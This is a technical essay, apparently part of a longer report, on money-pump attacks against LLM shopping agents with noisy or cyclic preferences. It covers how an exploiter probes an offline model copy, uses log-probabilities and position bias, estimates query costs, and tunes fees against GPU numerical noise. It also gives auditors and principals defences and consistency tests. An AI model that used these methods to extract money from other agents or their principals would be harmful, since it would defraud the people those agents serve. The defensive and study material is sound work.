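| Ranking for the episode | C for A | B for C | A for B | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | No | | | 0 |
| C-A-B | Yes | No | | 1 |
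| B-C-A | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |

The agent accepts one swap on average and never more than two. It then holds its favourite room and refuses all further swaps. At $1 per swap, the trader earns an average of $1 in total, and the agent has paid for a room it prefers, at least for the moment.

An exploiter who asks the copy about one pair at a time, with a fresh input for each question, sees the same two-thirds majorities in both cases. The exploiter therefore can't tell from these answers whether it would earn 67 cents per offer indefinitely or $1 per episode.

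In intermediate cases, where the agent has a probability r of drawing a new ranking after each offer, the long-run acceptance rate is r − r²/3. This is about 67% when r is 1, 42% when r is 0.5, and just under 10% when r is 0.1. The pump depends on how often the agent changes its mind, so an agent that keeps the same priorities throughout a negotiation is a poor target even if it chose them at random. A principal might encourage this consistency by keeping the agent's stated reasons in its input, so that an agent that has written "location matters most" sees that sentence when the next offer arrives.

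The protection lasts only until the episode ends. If the agent keeps its room but draws a new ranking in the next conversation, the trader can expect to make another dollar, and completes a lap about every three episodes.

### Majority voting

A common way to reduce noise is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. This makes a real cycle stronger. If the agent accepts each swap two thirds of the time and the principal takes the majority of five independent answers, the acceptance probability rises to 79%:

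10 × (2/3)³(1/3)² + 5 × (2/3)⁴(1/3) + (2/3)⁵ = 192/243

With 25 answers it is 96%. The average lap shortens from 4.5 offers to 3.8 with five votes, and to 3.1 with 25.

Each consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three swaps, so an agent that draws one ranking per answer can accept at most two thirds of them on average. If the software takes a vote over several answers for each swap, the average can exceed two thirds because the vote combines answers from different rankings.

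Five votes have about the same effect here as halving the temperature of a one-token choice, which would raise two thirds to 80%. Like a lower temperature, voting also makes an agent's sensible choices more reliable. An agent that makes a sensible choice 95% of the time makes it 99.9% of the time with five votes. In the fee model at temperature 1, voting cuts the acceptance of a $3 fee from 27% to 12%, because most answers are refusals, but raises the acceptance of a $1 fee from 73% to 88%. Voting therefore protects the agent from overcharging but makes it easier to exploit for a patient trader who asks for less than the swap is worth.

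### Does it help to foresee each draw?

Running a money pump depends much less on predicting each random choice than winning at rock-paper-scissors does, because a trader can hold stock and wait. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) prove a theorem to this effect in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, for consumers whose purchases are partly random.

Their trader sells the consumer whatever bundle the consumer wants at the day's prices and buys the same bundles in a cheaper order, rather than offering swaps around a loop. Their example has two goods. On one day the goods cost $1 and $2, and the consumer buys one unit of the first and two of the second for $5. On another day the prices are reversed, and the consumer buys two of the first and one of the second, again for $5. Each day, the trader sells the consumer's chosen bundle for $5 and buys the other for $4, finishing the two days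 $2 ahead with no change in stock.

The total money pump is the most a trader can earn by reordering purchases in this way. When prices and purchases are random, one trader might foresee all of them, while another knows only how often each set of prices and each bundle occurs. Lanier and colleagues show that the first trader's profit per period converges, with probability one, to what the second earns on average.

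Suppose hotel vouchers A and B cost $90 and $110 on odd days, and $110 and $90 on even days. An agent buys one voucher a day and tosses a coin to decide which, so it pays $100 on average. A trader buys the cheaper voucher every day for $90 and sells the agent the one it picks at that day's price. Half the trader's purchases are A and half are B, which matches the agent's demand over time, so the trader makes $10 a day on average. After 100 days, for example, the trader has bought 50 A vouchers and sold about 50, give or take five. Predicting the coin tosses would reduce the stock the trader has to carry but wouldn't raise its average profit.

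The theorem compares two traders who face the same noisy agent, not a noisy agent with a noiseless one. Noise can create a pump as well as weaken one. The coin-tossing agent has no preference cycle and loses $10 a day only because it ignores prices. Lanier and colleagues also prove that the long-run pump equals the smallest average value that the consumer could be wasting, where value is the worth of the goods minus the money spent. If both vouchers are worth the same to the principal, the agent wastes $20 on half the days, again an average of $10 a day.

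The result requires the pattern of prices and purchases to be stable over time, and events far apart to be almost independent. A model update would break that condition, as would a principal who gives the agent new instructions after a bad month. A trader who can make only a few sales to each agent also can't count on a long-run average. Apart from these limits, the theorem supports the view that not knowing the agent's random draws makes an exploiter's income less steady but doesn't lower it.

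### Do money pumps catch real choosers?

Philosophers and economists have long argued over whether agents with cyclic preferences would fall for money pumps. Most of them are asking whether such preferences are irrational, and some of their answers change when the question is how much an exploiter can earn.

Foresight is one defence against money pumps. The usual reply is a pump that works on agents that reason backwards from the last step. But that reasoning seems to assume that the agent would still trust itself to choose rationally after choosing irrationally. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* avoids this assumption with a pump in which the rational move at every step ends the trading. The trader who offers to go away for a dollar is using this kind of pump.

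The disputed assumption is easier to accept for an agent whose mistakes come from independent random draws, because one mistake is no evidence that it will make another. But the money pump for forward-looking agents yields only one payment, so it is worth much less to an exploiter than a loop that a myopic agent will follow indefinitely.

In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) show that behaviour can break every standard consistency assumption and still be invulnerable to money pumps. Such behaviour can also be what they call maximally opportunist, so the chooser's safety doesn't come merely from refusing to trade.

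Gustafsson discusses a similar idea called self-regulation. A self-regulating agent avoids, where it can, any option that might lead to an outcome it would have rejected at the start. Gustafsson holds that the argument for backward reasoning still shows such an agent to be irrational. The philosopher Arif Ahmed answers that the agent nevertheless avoids exploitation. Gustafsson fairly calls this irrelevant to whether preference cycles are irrational, but a principal would be satisfied with avoiding exploitation. Software that rejects any trade returning the agent to an earlier holding with less money would provide much of this protection at any temperature.

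Another proposal is that the agent be resolute, which means making a plan, such as keeping room A, and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that following the plan means acting against one's own preferences at the moment of choice. If the agent changes its preferences to fit the plan, he argues, it has conceded that the old ones were a problem. And if making the plan removes the agent's ability to deviate, the agent no longer faces the decision in the pump. These are good replies in an argument about rationality, but a principal can choose to change the decision the agent faces, for example by locking the booking once the agent has made it.

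Experiments have found that people don't let themselves be pumped continuously. Gustafsson doesn't see this as a problem for the money-pump argument, because people who change their preferences to escape a pump seem to have learned the argument's lesson. An agent that handles every offer as a new request can't learn that lesson during the trades, so the human evidence gives its principal little reason to expect it to escape.

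Some critics say the losses are too small to matter. Gustafsson answers that paying anything for what one could have kept for free is enough to show irrationality, and he describes a version in which the agent pays more than a million dollars. The amount does matter to an exploiter, who may find a preference so weak that the agent wouldn't pay even one cent to satisfy it. For such cases, Gustafsson suggests making the payment uncertain. An agent that values a swap at 0.4 cents should accept it with a 30% chance of a one-cent charge. The exploiter then averages 0.3 cents per swap, and this income is random even though the agent's choices are not.

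Noisy choices also may not reveal whether an agent's preferences are cyclic. In *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023) study choosers who pick each option in proportion to the strength of a possibly cyclic preference. They assume a form of monotonicity, which implies that improving an option never makes it less likely to be chosen. Under this condition, the choices from any one menu are identical to those of a chooser with transitive values who likes to randomise. Choice data alone can't distinguish the two, so they suggest looking at other evidence, such as decision times. The trader doesn't need to distinguish them, because only the acceptance probabilities affect the profit.

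*Against Dutch Book Arguments* (2016), a blog post, questions whether consistency is worth the effort. Keeping all one's preferences transitive can take an enormous amount of knowledge and computation, while a money pump is a danger only when someone is trying to run one. The post compares avoiding cycles for fear of money pumps to never going outside for fear of being attacked.

This objection is stronger when exploiters are rare. If an agent with a $50 cap meets an exploiter once in every thousand sessions and loses the full $50 each time, its principal loses an average of five cents a session, which may be less than the cost of checking every purchase for consistency. Offline copies weaken the objection because an exploiter can use one to find a cycle once, then use that cycle against every agent that runs the same model. If one session in twenty involved an exploiter, the average loss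 would be $2.50.

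## Telling a cycle from noise with offline queries

The exploiter's plan makes money only if the cycle is real. How hard this is to check depends mostly on whether the exploiter can see the copy's probabilities or only its answers. An auditor working for the principal faces the same problem, and may also want to show that there is no cycle.

### When the copy shows its probabilities

With an open-weight model, the exploiter runs the prompt through the network once (a forward pass) and reads the logits of the two options. A logit gap of 0.2, for example, means the model picks the favored option 55% of the time at temperature 1. Sampling noise doesn't affect the logits because the software computes them before it draws a token. Fifty items make 1,225 pairs, so 1,225 passes measure the preference in every pair.

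Some commercial services return log-probabilities alongside the answer. These work just as well, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the logit gap. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the endpoints (one provider's version of one model) they could reach on OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. Those endpoints included every available xAI model and the GPT-4.1 series. Buchanan and Foster write that OpenAI's interface exposes none, so availability probably depends on the model and the date. The services list log-probabilities for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. If an option isn't on the list, the exploiter learns only that it is no more likely than the last token shown.

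Log-probabilities from a commercial service vary a little between identical requests. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, each token's log-probability fluctuated around an average. An exploiter can average several readings to reduce this fluctuation, which matters only for pairs of options that are almost tied.

Position bias is a bigger problem, and reading the logits doesn't remove it. Suppose the logit gap in favour of A is 1.2 when A is listed first and −0.4 when it is listed second. Buchanan and Foster average the two orders, which gives a gap of 0.4, or a 60% probability of choosing A. An auditor should do the same, because a bias towards the first option could otherwise look like a cycle. An exploiter who controls the wording can list A first and raise the probability to 77%.

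### When the copy shows only its answers

If the exploiter sees only A or B, it has to ask the same question many times and count. The usual test declares a preference for A when a chooser with no preference would produce so many As less than 5% of the time. If the true rate is p, the number of queries at which the expected result just reaches this threshold is approximately

n = 1.645² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

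This gives about 268 queries at a true rate of 55%, 65 at 60% and 8 at 75%. But the observed rate falls below the true rate about as often as above it, so a test of this size succeeds only about half the time.

A cycle needs three preferences, each confirmed by its own test. If each test succeeds half the time, all three succeed only one time in eight. For an 80% chance that all three succeed, each needs a 93% chance, so 1.645 in the formula becomes 1.645 + 1.463.

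The exploiter can also divide the 5% significance level by three, known as the Bonferroni correction, which raises the threshold from 1.645 to 2.128. This limits to 5% the chance that any of the three preferences is a false finding. An auditor who reports each preference separately needs the correction, but someone who claims only that the whole cycle exists doesn't strictly need it, because all three tests have to succeed first.

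| True rate on each pair | Queries per pair, one test succeeds half the time | All three succeed 80% of the time | The same, with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 268 | 956 | 1,277 |
| 60% | 65 | 232 | 310 |
| 75% | 8 | 29 | 39 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of queries needed when samples are small. At a true rate of 75%, an exact test needs 13 queries rather than 8 to succeed at least half the time.

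A few queries will be enough for some models. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times. At temperature 1, at least nine of the ten answers matched on 94% of questions for Llama 3.3 70B but only 11% for Llama 3 8B. In a choice between two products, nine matching answers out of ten would be significant even with the Bonferroni correction. But the study used exam questions with correct answers, and a model may answer much less consistently when choosing between two similar hotel rooms.

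Pinhanez and colleagues treat picking A in nine out of ten queries as equivalent to a 99% rate, which is too generous for estimating income. An agent that picks A only 75% of the time has about a 24% chance of picking it at least nine times in ten queries.

If the exploiter can set the copy's temperature, it can find the direction of a one-token preference with far fewer queries, because a lower temperature strengthens the preference without reversing it. A 55% preference at temperature 1 becomes a 73% preference at 0.2, so the number of queries in the first column of the table falls from 268 to about 10. The exploiter can map the directions at a low temperature and then measure the acceptance probabilities only for promising loops.

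The exploiter needs to query each pair separately, because inferring one preference from others can't save many queries. Answers about A and B and about B and C would help predict the choice between A and C if each item had a fixed score, but someone looking for a cycle can't assume fixed scores, because they rule cycles out. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that even assuming there are no majority cycles isn't enough on its own to estimate the choice probabilities usefully from sparse data.

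An agent that reasons or uses tools before choosing has to be run from start to finish for each answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) bounds how far the observed agreement between runs can be from the true rate. With 95% confidence, the error is at most 43 percentage points after 10 runs and 30 points after 20, while three runs give the exploiter almost no information. The bound is cautious; the usual approximation gives about 22 points at 20 runs. Both assume independent runs, so an exploiter testing a shopping agent has to empty the basket and reset any shared database between runs.

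### How noise creates false cycles

A model with no preferences often looks cyclic. If it chooses at random between each pair of A, B and C, there are eight equally likely sets of answers, and two of them form a loop, one in each direction. So on average a quarter of triples look like cycles. Taking the majority of several answers doesn't help, because with any odd number of queries each option is still equally likely to win. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) classes such a chooser as fully rational, since it behaves like someone indifferent between all the options.

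A model with a consistent but weak ranking does only slightly better. Suppose it picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 69% of the time, as it would if each item had a fixed score. If the exploiter asks about each pair once, the chance of a loop is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69 = 22%

Repeating offline queries helps tell a cycle from noise. Taking the majority of 25 answers per pair lowers the chance of a false cycle to about 4%. Buchanan and Foster used 25 queries per pair in their transitivity tests of Claude and GPT models. That is plenty for strong preferences, but if an agent picks its preferred option only 55% of the time, the majority of 25 answers will favor the other option 31% of the time.

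When there are too few answers to test each pair, a researcher can compare the total number of loops with the number noise would produce. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to choose between films, with 20,000 comparisons per model. Their 200 films make 19,900 pairs, so each model compared each pair about once on average. They compared the observed share of loops with the shares from two simulated choosers given the same pairs the same number of times. One chose by coin toss, and the other gave each film a fixed strength and chose it with probability proportional to that strength. More loops than the second chooser produced would suggest real cycles.

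Jee and Shaw ran the models at temperature zero, where a loop may recur every time. The simulation would count such a loop as chance even though an exploiter could use it. They also asked about some pairs ten times to check that the answers repeated, which is a more direct test for an exploiter. Because they put the two films in each pair in random order, position bias could produce some of the loops.

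Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, test for cycles in numerical comparisons, such as logit gaps with some random error. They split the gaps into a part that fixed scores can explain and a cyclic part. In a triple with a cyclic part, the gaps around the loop don't add up to zero, and their sum determines how much a trader can earn by setting a different fee for each swap. The test can detect the cyclic part only if the data include all three pairs of such a triple. For large sets of items, they also give a condition on how much cyclic structure the test needs, which one isolated cycle doesn't meet. An auditor's overall test could therefore miss a single cycle that is enough for an exploiter.

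Significant majorities on all three pairs don't prove that the agent will trade around the cycle, because it may draw one consistent ranking at random and keep it for the whole episode. Ok and Tserenjigmid found that 4 of 26 people in two choice experiments had cyclic majorities that a random mixture of consistent rankings could explain.

To tell the difference, the exploiter can test the copy on whole laps, with all three swaps in sequence, instead of on isolated pairs. An agent that accepts each swap two thirds of the time will complete 30% of laps if it draws a new ranking for every answer, and none if it keeps one ranking for the episode. A single completed lap therefore rules out a fixed ranking, and nine attempts without a completed lap are significant evidence against fresh draws.

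### Why the best-looking cycle disappoints

The more possible cycles an exploiter checks, the more false ones it finds. Fifty items form 19,600 triples. Even if the exploiter requires all three preferences in a triple to be significant at 5%, a completely indifferent model will produce about five false cycles on average.

The loop that looks most promising in a search usually looks that way partly by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024) explain in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* that the best candidate's observed performance is biased upwards because the selection favours candidates whose random errors happened to be positive.

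Suppose an exploiter tests 100 unrelated loops, with 25 queries on each of the three offers in a loop, and the model's true acceptance probability is 50% for every offer. The best loop will show an average acceptance rate of about 64%. At a $1 fee, the exploiter expects to collect 64 cents per offer on that loop but collects 50 cents on average. If each offer costs 55 cents to make, the exploiter loses an average of 5 cents per offer instead of making the expected 9 cents.

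The remedy is to retest the chosen loop on the copy with fresh queries, ignoring the answers that led to its selection. In this example, 100 fresh queries per offer would put the average within about six percentage points of the true 50% in 95% of retests. If the exploiter retests the ten best loops, it should divide the 5% error rate by ten, since each retest is another chance to mistake noise for a cycle. At this stricter rate, testing loops with a true rate of 60% takes about 392 fresh queries per pair.

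An auditor who has only an old log can't query the agent again but can correct the estimate for selection bias. Zrnic and Fithian offer a method that works even when the candidates are related, such as loops that share a pair. *MUSE* (2025) describes shrinkage, which reduces the selected estimates to offset the bias. *Valuing Winners* (2026) presents three ways to measure the bias. The first compares the estimate with the selected option's true value, the second compares it with the true value of the best available option, and the third focuses on the comparison with a control. An exploiter's income depends on the selected loop's true value, and the best available loop matters only for deciding whether to keep searching.

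### Showing that there is no cycle

Failing to find a cycle doesn't show that the agent is safe, because the auditor may have made too few queries. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual test by starting from the assumption that there is a cycle. The auditor can reject this assumption only with strong enough evidence of a consistent ranking.

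For each triple, the test works as follows:

1. Take the observed shares in the direction of the loop: A over B, B over C and C over A.
2. For each share x below one half, calculate 2n × (x ln 2x + (1 − x) ln(2 − 2x)), where n is the number of queries per pair, and add up the results. This measures how strongly the data contradict the loop.
3. Do the same for the shares above one half, which contradict the loop in the other direction.
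4. Keep the smaller of the two totals.

The auditor can declare the ranking consistent, with a 5% error rate in large samples, if this number is above 4.23 for every triple.

Suppose the auditor asks about each pair 100 times, and the agent picks A over B 70 times and B over C 70 times. If it picks A over C 60 times, the result is 4.03, which isn't quite enough for the triple to pass. If it picks A over C 61 times, the result is 4.88, and the triple passes.

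Toyoda proves that the auditor's threshold of 4.23 stays the same for any number of items, because every triple must pass before the auditor declares the ranking consistent. An exploiter needs only one triple to look cyclic, so searching more triples makes a false cycle more likely to turn up by chance. In simulations of a real cycle where the agent chose the preferred item 60% of the time at each step, the auditor's test never wrongly declared the ranking consistent in 2,000 attempts, even with only 100 queries per pair.

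The test covers only majority cycles, so an agent can pass it and still lose money through differences in the strength of its preferences.

### From the copy to the live agent

If the copy and the live agent each choose with a single token and the exploiter knows both temperatures, it can convert the copy's choice rates into the live agent's by raising the odds to the power of the copy's temperature divided by the live agent's. Suppose the copy picks A 60 times out of 100 at temperature 1, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. For a live agent at temperature 0.5, the estimate becomes 69% and the interval widens to 51% to 84%. If the exploiter doesn't know the live temperature, it still knows which option the agent prefers, but not how often the agent will choose it.

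Some differences between the copy and the live agent can't be converted, such as an unknown top-p setting. If the copy gives the same answer 100 times out of 100, the underlying probability could be 99.9%, or it could be 92% with top-p sampling removing the other option. The two cases would lead to very different behavior in a live agent that samples without top-p at a higher temperature. Hidden reasoning can't be converted either, so an exploiter dealing with a reasoning agent has to run the copy at a temperature and effort level as close as possible to the live agent's.

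The model can also change after the exploiter has mapped its preferences. Chauvin and colleagues monitored the log-probabilities of 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They detected 2.2 changes per endpoint per year at one provider, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. At the higher rate, an endpoint has about a 17% chance of changing within a month of being mapped. Many of these changes will leave a strong cycle intact, since the method also detects new hardware and very small adjustments to a model.

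The exploiter can use the same method to check whether the agent's model has changed. Requesting one token every hour costs about 14 cents a year at the GPT-4.1 price given in the paper. The method works only on services that return log-probabilities, and it can't detect a change in the principal's instructions.

An exploiter can prepare for instructions it can't see by testing each loop under several versions of the prompt and keeping only the loops that appear under most of them. Chawla and colleagues used four wordings of each question and both orders of the options, which multiplies the number of queries by eight. The exploiter can also compare the live agent's first answers with the copy's predictions. If the copy predicts 73% acceptance, five refusals in a row should happen about once in 700 attempts, so seeing them would give the exploiter good reason to stop.

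### What the queries cost

Suppose an exploiter looks for a cycle among fifty gift cards. It asks about each of the 1,225 pairs 65 times, then asks about each pair in the ten best loops another 392 times, for a total of 91,385 queries. Each query has 200 input tokens and one output token. At the GPT-4.1 price that Chauvin and colleagues use, $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, a query costs about 0.06 cents.

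A tool-using agent costs much more to run. According to Mehta, three runs of a question-answering agent cost about 3 to 15 cents, or 1 to 5 cents each. The table compares these costs with the income from an agent that accepts a $1 fee 73% of the time, assuming refusals cost nothing.

| What the copy provides | Queries | Cost | Offers needed to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities, both orders | 2,450 | $1.50 | 3 |
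| One-token answers | 91,385 | $56 | 77 |
| Answers after reasoning and tool use | 91,385 | $914 to $4,569 | 1,250 to 6,250 |

With one-token answers, the search costs about $56, slightly more than the $50 spending cap of a single live agent. If the agent reasons and uses tools, the exploiter would have to take the full $50 from between 19 and 92 agents to recover the cost of the search. Including 3,000 tokens of instructions in every query raises the cost of the one-token search to about $820.

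An exploiter who wants only strong cycles can spend less on queries. The agent in this example prefers each swap 88% of the time before the fee. If the exploiter asks about each pair ten times and keeps only loops where at least eight of the ten answers agree on every pair, it has about a 71% chance of finding this cycle. The first stage then costs $7.50 instead of $49, and an indifferent model would produce only about six false loops to retest. Weak cycles take the most queries to find and bring in the least money, so most exploiters would have little reason to look for them.

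The biggest unknown is how often a search finds a usable cycle. If only one in twenty sets of fifty products contained one, the exploiter would spend about $1,100 on one-token queries for each success and need about 1,500 offers to recover that money. One agent with a $50 budget could not cover the expense, but 23 such agents running the same model could.

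## Laboratory measurements of variation at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, which should make its answers repeatable, an agent sometimes gives different answers to the same offer. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' cultural values, quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that results at this setting "will not be fully deterministic".

Some of the variation is ordinary sampling, because some services ignore the temperature setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model does, according to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). The rest is numerical nondeterminism. Whether it can interrupt a money pump depends on how far it moves the logits relative to the agent's logit gaps.

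### How other people's requests change an answer

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101.

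A language model's logits come from a long series of such sums. The programs that calculate them on a graphics processor (GPU), called kernels, add in whatever order is fastest for the current batch, the group of requests that the server is processing together. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute whole sums, but with a small one some cores would sit idle, so the kernel may split a sum between several cores and add up their subtotals. Splitting the sum changes the order of the additions, and therefore the rounding.

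Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. An agent's request might share a batch with three others at dawn and thirty at noon, and the logits computed for it will differ slightly. If the logits for rooms A and C are almost equal, that difference can change which room the agent picks.

Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives this account. An older explanation is that the GPU's cores add their results to a shared total as they finish, so the order of addition is random even when the batch stays the same. He writes that a language model normally does no additions of this kind when it generates text. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result each time, but multiplying a single row by a matrix gives a different result when the row is in a batch of 2,048 rows than when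 it is alone.

An experiment in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) supports the newer account. Each text was run through a model twice alone and then in a larger batch. The two solo runs always agreed about the most likely token, but the batched runs sometimes differed from them. If random scheduling of parallel threads were the cause, the solo runs should sometimes have disagreed too. That older explanation is still common, and *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it to account for the changing order.

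The cause of the variation matters to a trader who wants to repeat a refused offer. If the cause is random scheduling, each repeat would be a new draw. If it is the batch, an agent at temperature zero may keep refusing until its server's traffic changes. Different batch sizes may also produce only a few distinct results. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found identical statistics for the disturbance at batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, which suggests that the kernels added numbers in the same order at all three.

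### One prompt, 1,000 completions

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open-weight model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Later near-ties between candidate tokens split these two groups further.

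All 1,000 completions were identical with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This is strong evidence that batching caused the differences.

The count of 80 overstates how erratic a trader would find the model. An agent choosing at the 103rd token would have made the same choice 99.2% of the time, and an agent that answers with a single token can diverge only at that token.

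### How far the probabilities move

Comparing texts shows only the disturbances large enough to change a token. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured the token probabilities instead. They tested four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three NVIDIA GPUs and a Huawei accelerator. They ran each test question alongside other randomly chosen questions in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16, and repeated each configuration 50 times. They compared probabilities only up to the first point where any two runs produced different tokens, so that the preceding text was always the same.

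The probabilities varied noticeably when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9, and very little when they were close to 0 or 1. The variation in the logits, however, was similar across the whole range. Fu and colleagues explain the difference by the shape of the softmax function. For a choice between two options, a small change δ in the logit gap changes the probability P by approximately

P(1 − P) × δ/T

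At temperature 1, a change of 0.05 in the gap shifts a choice probability of 50% by 1.25 percentage points, one of 90% by 0.45 points, and one of 99% by 0.05 points.

Among the ten most likely tokens at each step, about 90% had probabilities that varied by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, and only about 1% had probabilities that varied by 5 points or more. But most of the top-ten tokens had probabilities close to zero, so these figures are weak evidence about close choices. A five-point range around 50% would mean that the logit gap had changed by about 0.2.

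The results were similar across all four models, all four processors, and versions of Google's Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. An exploiter therefore can't assume that a larger model will be less affected.

The effect of batch size is less clear. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones, and Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found almost no trend between batch sizes of 2 and 64. This disagreement isn't surprising if each kernel switches between a few methods at particular sizes. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, batching disturbed more than half of the logit gaps with 256-token text and none with 512-token text. They warn that someone who tested only the longer text would conclude that the model was deterministic.

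### Numerical precision

The size of the disturbance depends heavily on how many digits the computer keeps for each number. Models usually run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format with seven bits for a number's significant digits. FP16 has ten such bits and FP32 has 23. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared the three formats on a small Qwen model, running each text alone and then in a batch of 32. The last column below shows how much each disturbance would change a 50% choice probability at temperature 1.

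| Format | Standard deviation of the change in the logit gap | 99.9th percentile | Changed tokens in 32,640 steps | Effect on a 50% choice: standard deviation, 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.084 | 0.375 | 320 | 2.1 points, 9.3 points |
| FP16 | 0.011 | 0.047 | 45 | 0.3 points, 1.2 points |
| FP32 | 0.000012 | 0.000055 | 0 | Under 0.002 points |

The smallest non-zero disturbance was eight times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as expected given that BF16 has three fewer bits of precision. About half the disturbances in both 16-bit formats were exactly zero because the underlying error was too small to change the last stored digit.

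Yuan and colleagues found the same ordering in complete answers. They ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations (two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes). For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of maths problems, more than 90% of the answers diverged at some point in BF16 runs, compared with 2.2% in FP32 runs.

A disturbance can also grow inside a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts have almost equal scores, rounding can change which one the router selects, and this changes the rest of the calculation. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes this mechanism. In *Variational Routing* (2026), adding a little noise to the inputs of a 3-billion-parameter model's routers changed the selected experts, especially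 in certain layers. That noise was deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often batching has the same effect.

Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman test, is a mixture of experts, but that doesn't prove that routing caused its 80 completions. Verma (2026) cautions in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that comparing two models can't show that one part of their design caused a difference unless the models otherwise match. Most of the detailed logit measurements come from smaller models without experts, so the disturbances could be bigger in the largest commercial models.

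### What this does to a purchase

Suppose an agent's logit gap in favour of a swap is 0.5 after the fee, and batching changes the gap by up to 0.05 in either direction. The gap stays between 0.45 and 0.55, so at temperature zero the agent accepts every time. At temperature 1 it accepts about 62% of the time, and batching shifts that rate by about 1.2 percentage points at most. This numerical noise has a much smaller effect than sampling, which makes the agent refuse about 38% of these offers.

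Disturbances in BF16 can exceed 0.05, but they are rarely large enough to reverse a gap of 0.5. In a separate FP16 test by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, all 62 changed tokens came from steps with a gap below 0.05, and none from the other 31,235 steps. In their BF16 tests, tokens changed at gaps of up to 0.5 in an ordinary fine-tuned model, and one changed at a gap of 0.875 in a model with special training. The median gap at which a token changed was 0.125.

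Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, use a more cautious bound. If no logit moves by more than ε, the top option's logit can fall by ε while another's rises by ε, so only a gap of less than 2ε can reverse. The largest single-logit disturbances they measured in five models ranged from 0.5 to 4.2, so the bound would not rule out reversals of even some strong preferences. But these figures are worst cases over the 50 most likely tokens, and a shift shared by two options doesn't change the gap between them. In practice, batching changed only 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens.

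Numerical noise also barely changes a trader's average income. For example, a trader earns an average of $73 from 100 offers to the agent that pays a $1 fee 73% of the time at temperature 1. If disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.084 are equally likely to help or hurt the trader, they lower the agent's acceptance rate by about 0.03 percentage points, which reduces that income by about three cents.

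Yuan and colleagues argue that numerical noise also matters under sampling, because average scores differed between hardware configurations. In BF16, one model's average score on 30 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across configurations. But sampling alone could produce up to 2.3 points with that many attempts, and the measured figure fell to 0.4 points with 64 attempts. Rounding probably changed which tokens the software drew without changing their probabilities much. That would prevent an exact replay, but it wouldn't protect an agent from a trader who relies on averages.

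### Raising the fee to the point of indifference

Numerical noise matters more when the trader tries to charge the highest fee the agent will pay. In the fee model, each dollar of fee lowers the logit gap by 1, so a noiseless agent accepts any fee below $2 for a swap it values at $2. But a fee of $1.95 leaves a gap of only 0.05, which ordinary BF16 noise can reverse.

The table assumes that the agent runs at temperature zero and that the disturbances follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.084.

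| Fee | Agent accepts | Profit per offer |
|---|---|---|
| $1.62 | Over 99.9% | $1.62 |
| $1.82 | 98% | $1.79 |
| $1.90 | 88% | $1.68 |
| $1.95 | 72% | $1.41 |
| $2.00 | 50% | $1.00 |

The trader's best fee is about $1.82, so the noise reduces the profit from almost $2.00 to $1.79. The agent behaves as if it were sampling at a temperature of about 0.05. In FP16, the same calculation gives a profit of about $1.97.

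A trader who raises the fee until the agent starts refusing will therefore see erratic answers near the limit, but can avoid most of them by charging about 20 cents less. The real disturbances are less smooth than a bell curve, and a trader who repeats an offer under the same traffic may get the same refusal. Even so, noise of this size protects only the last few cents of the agent's money.

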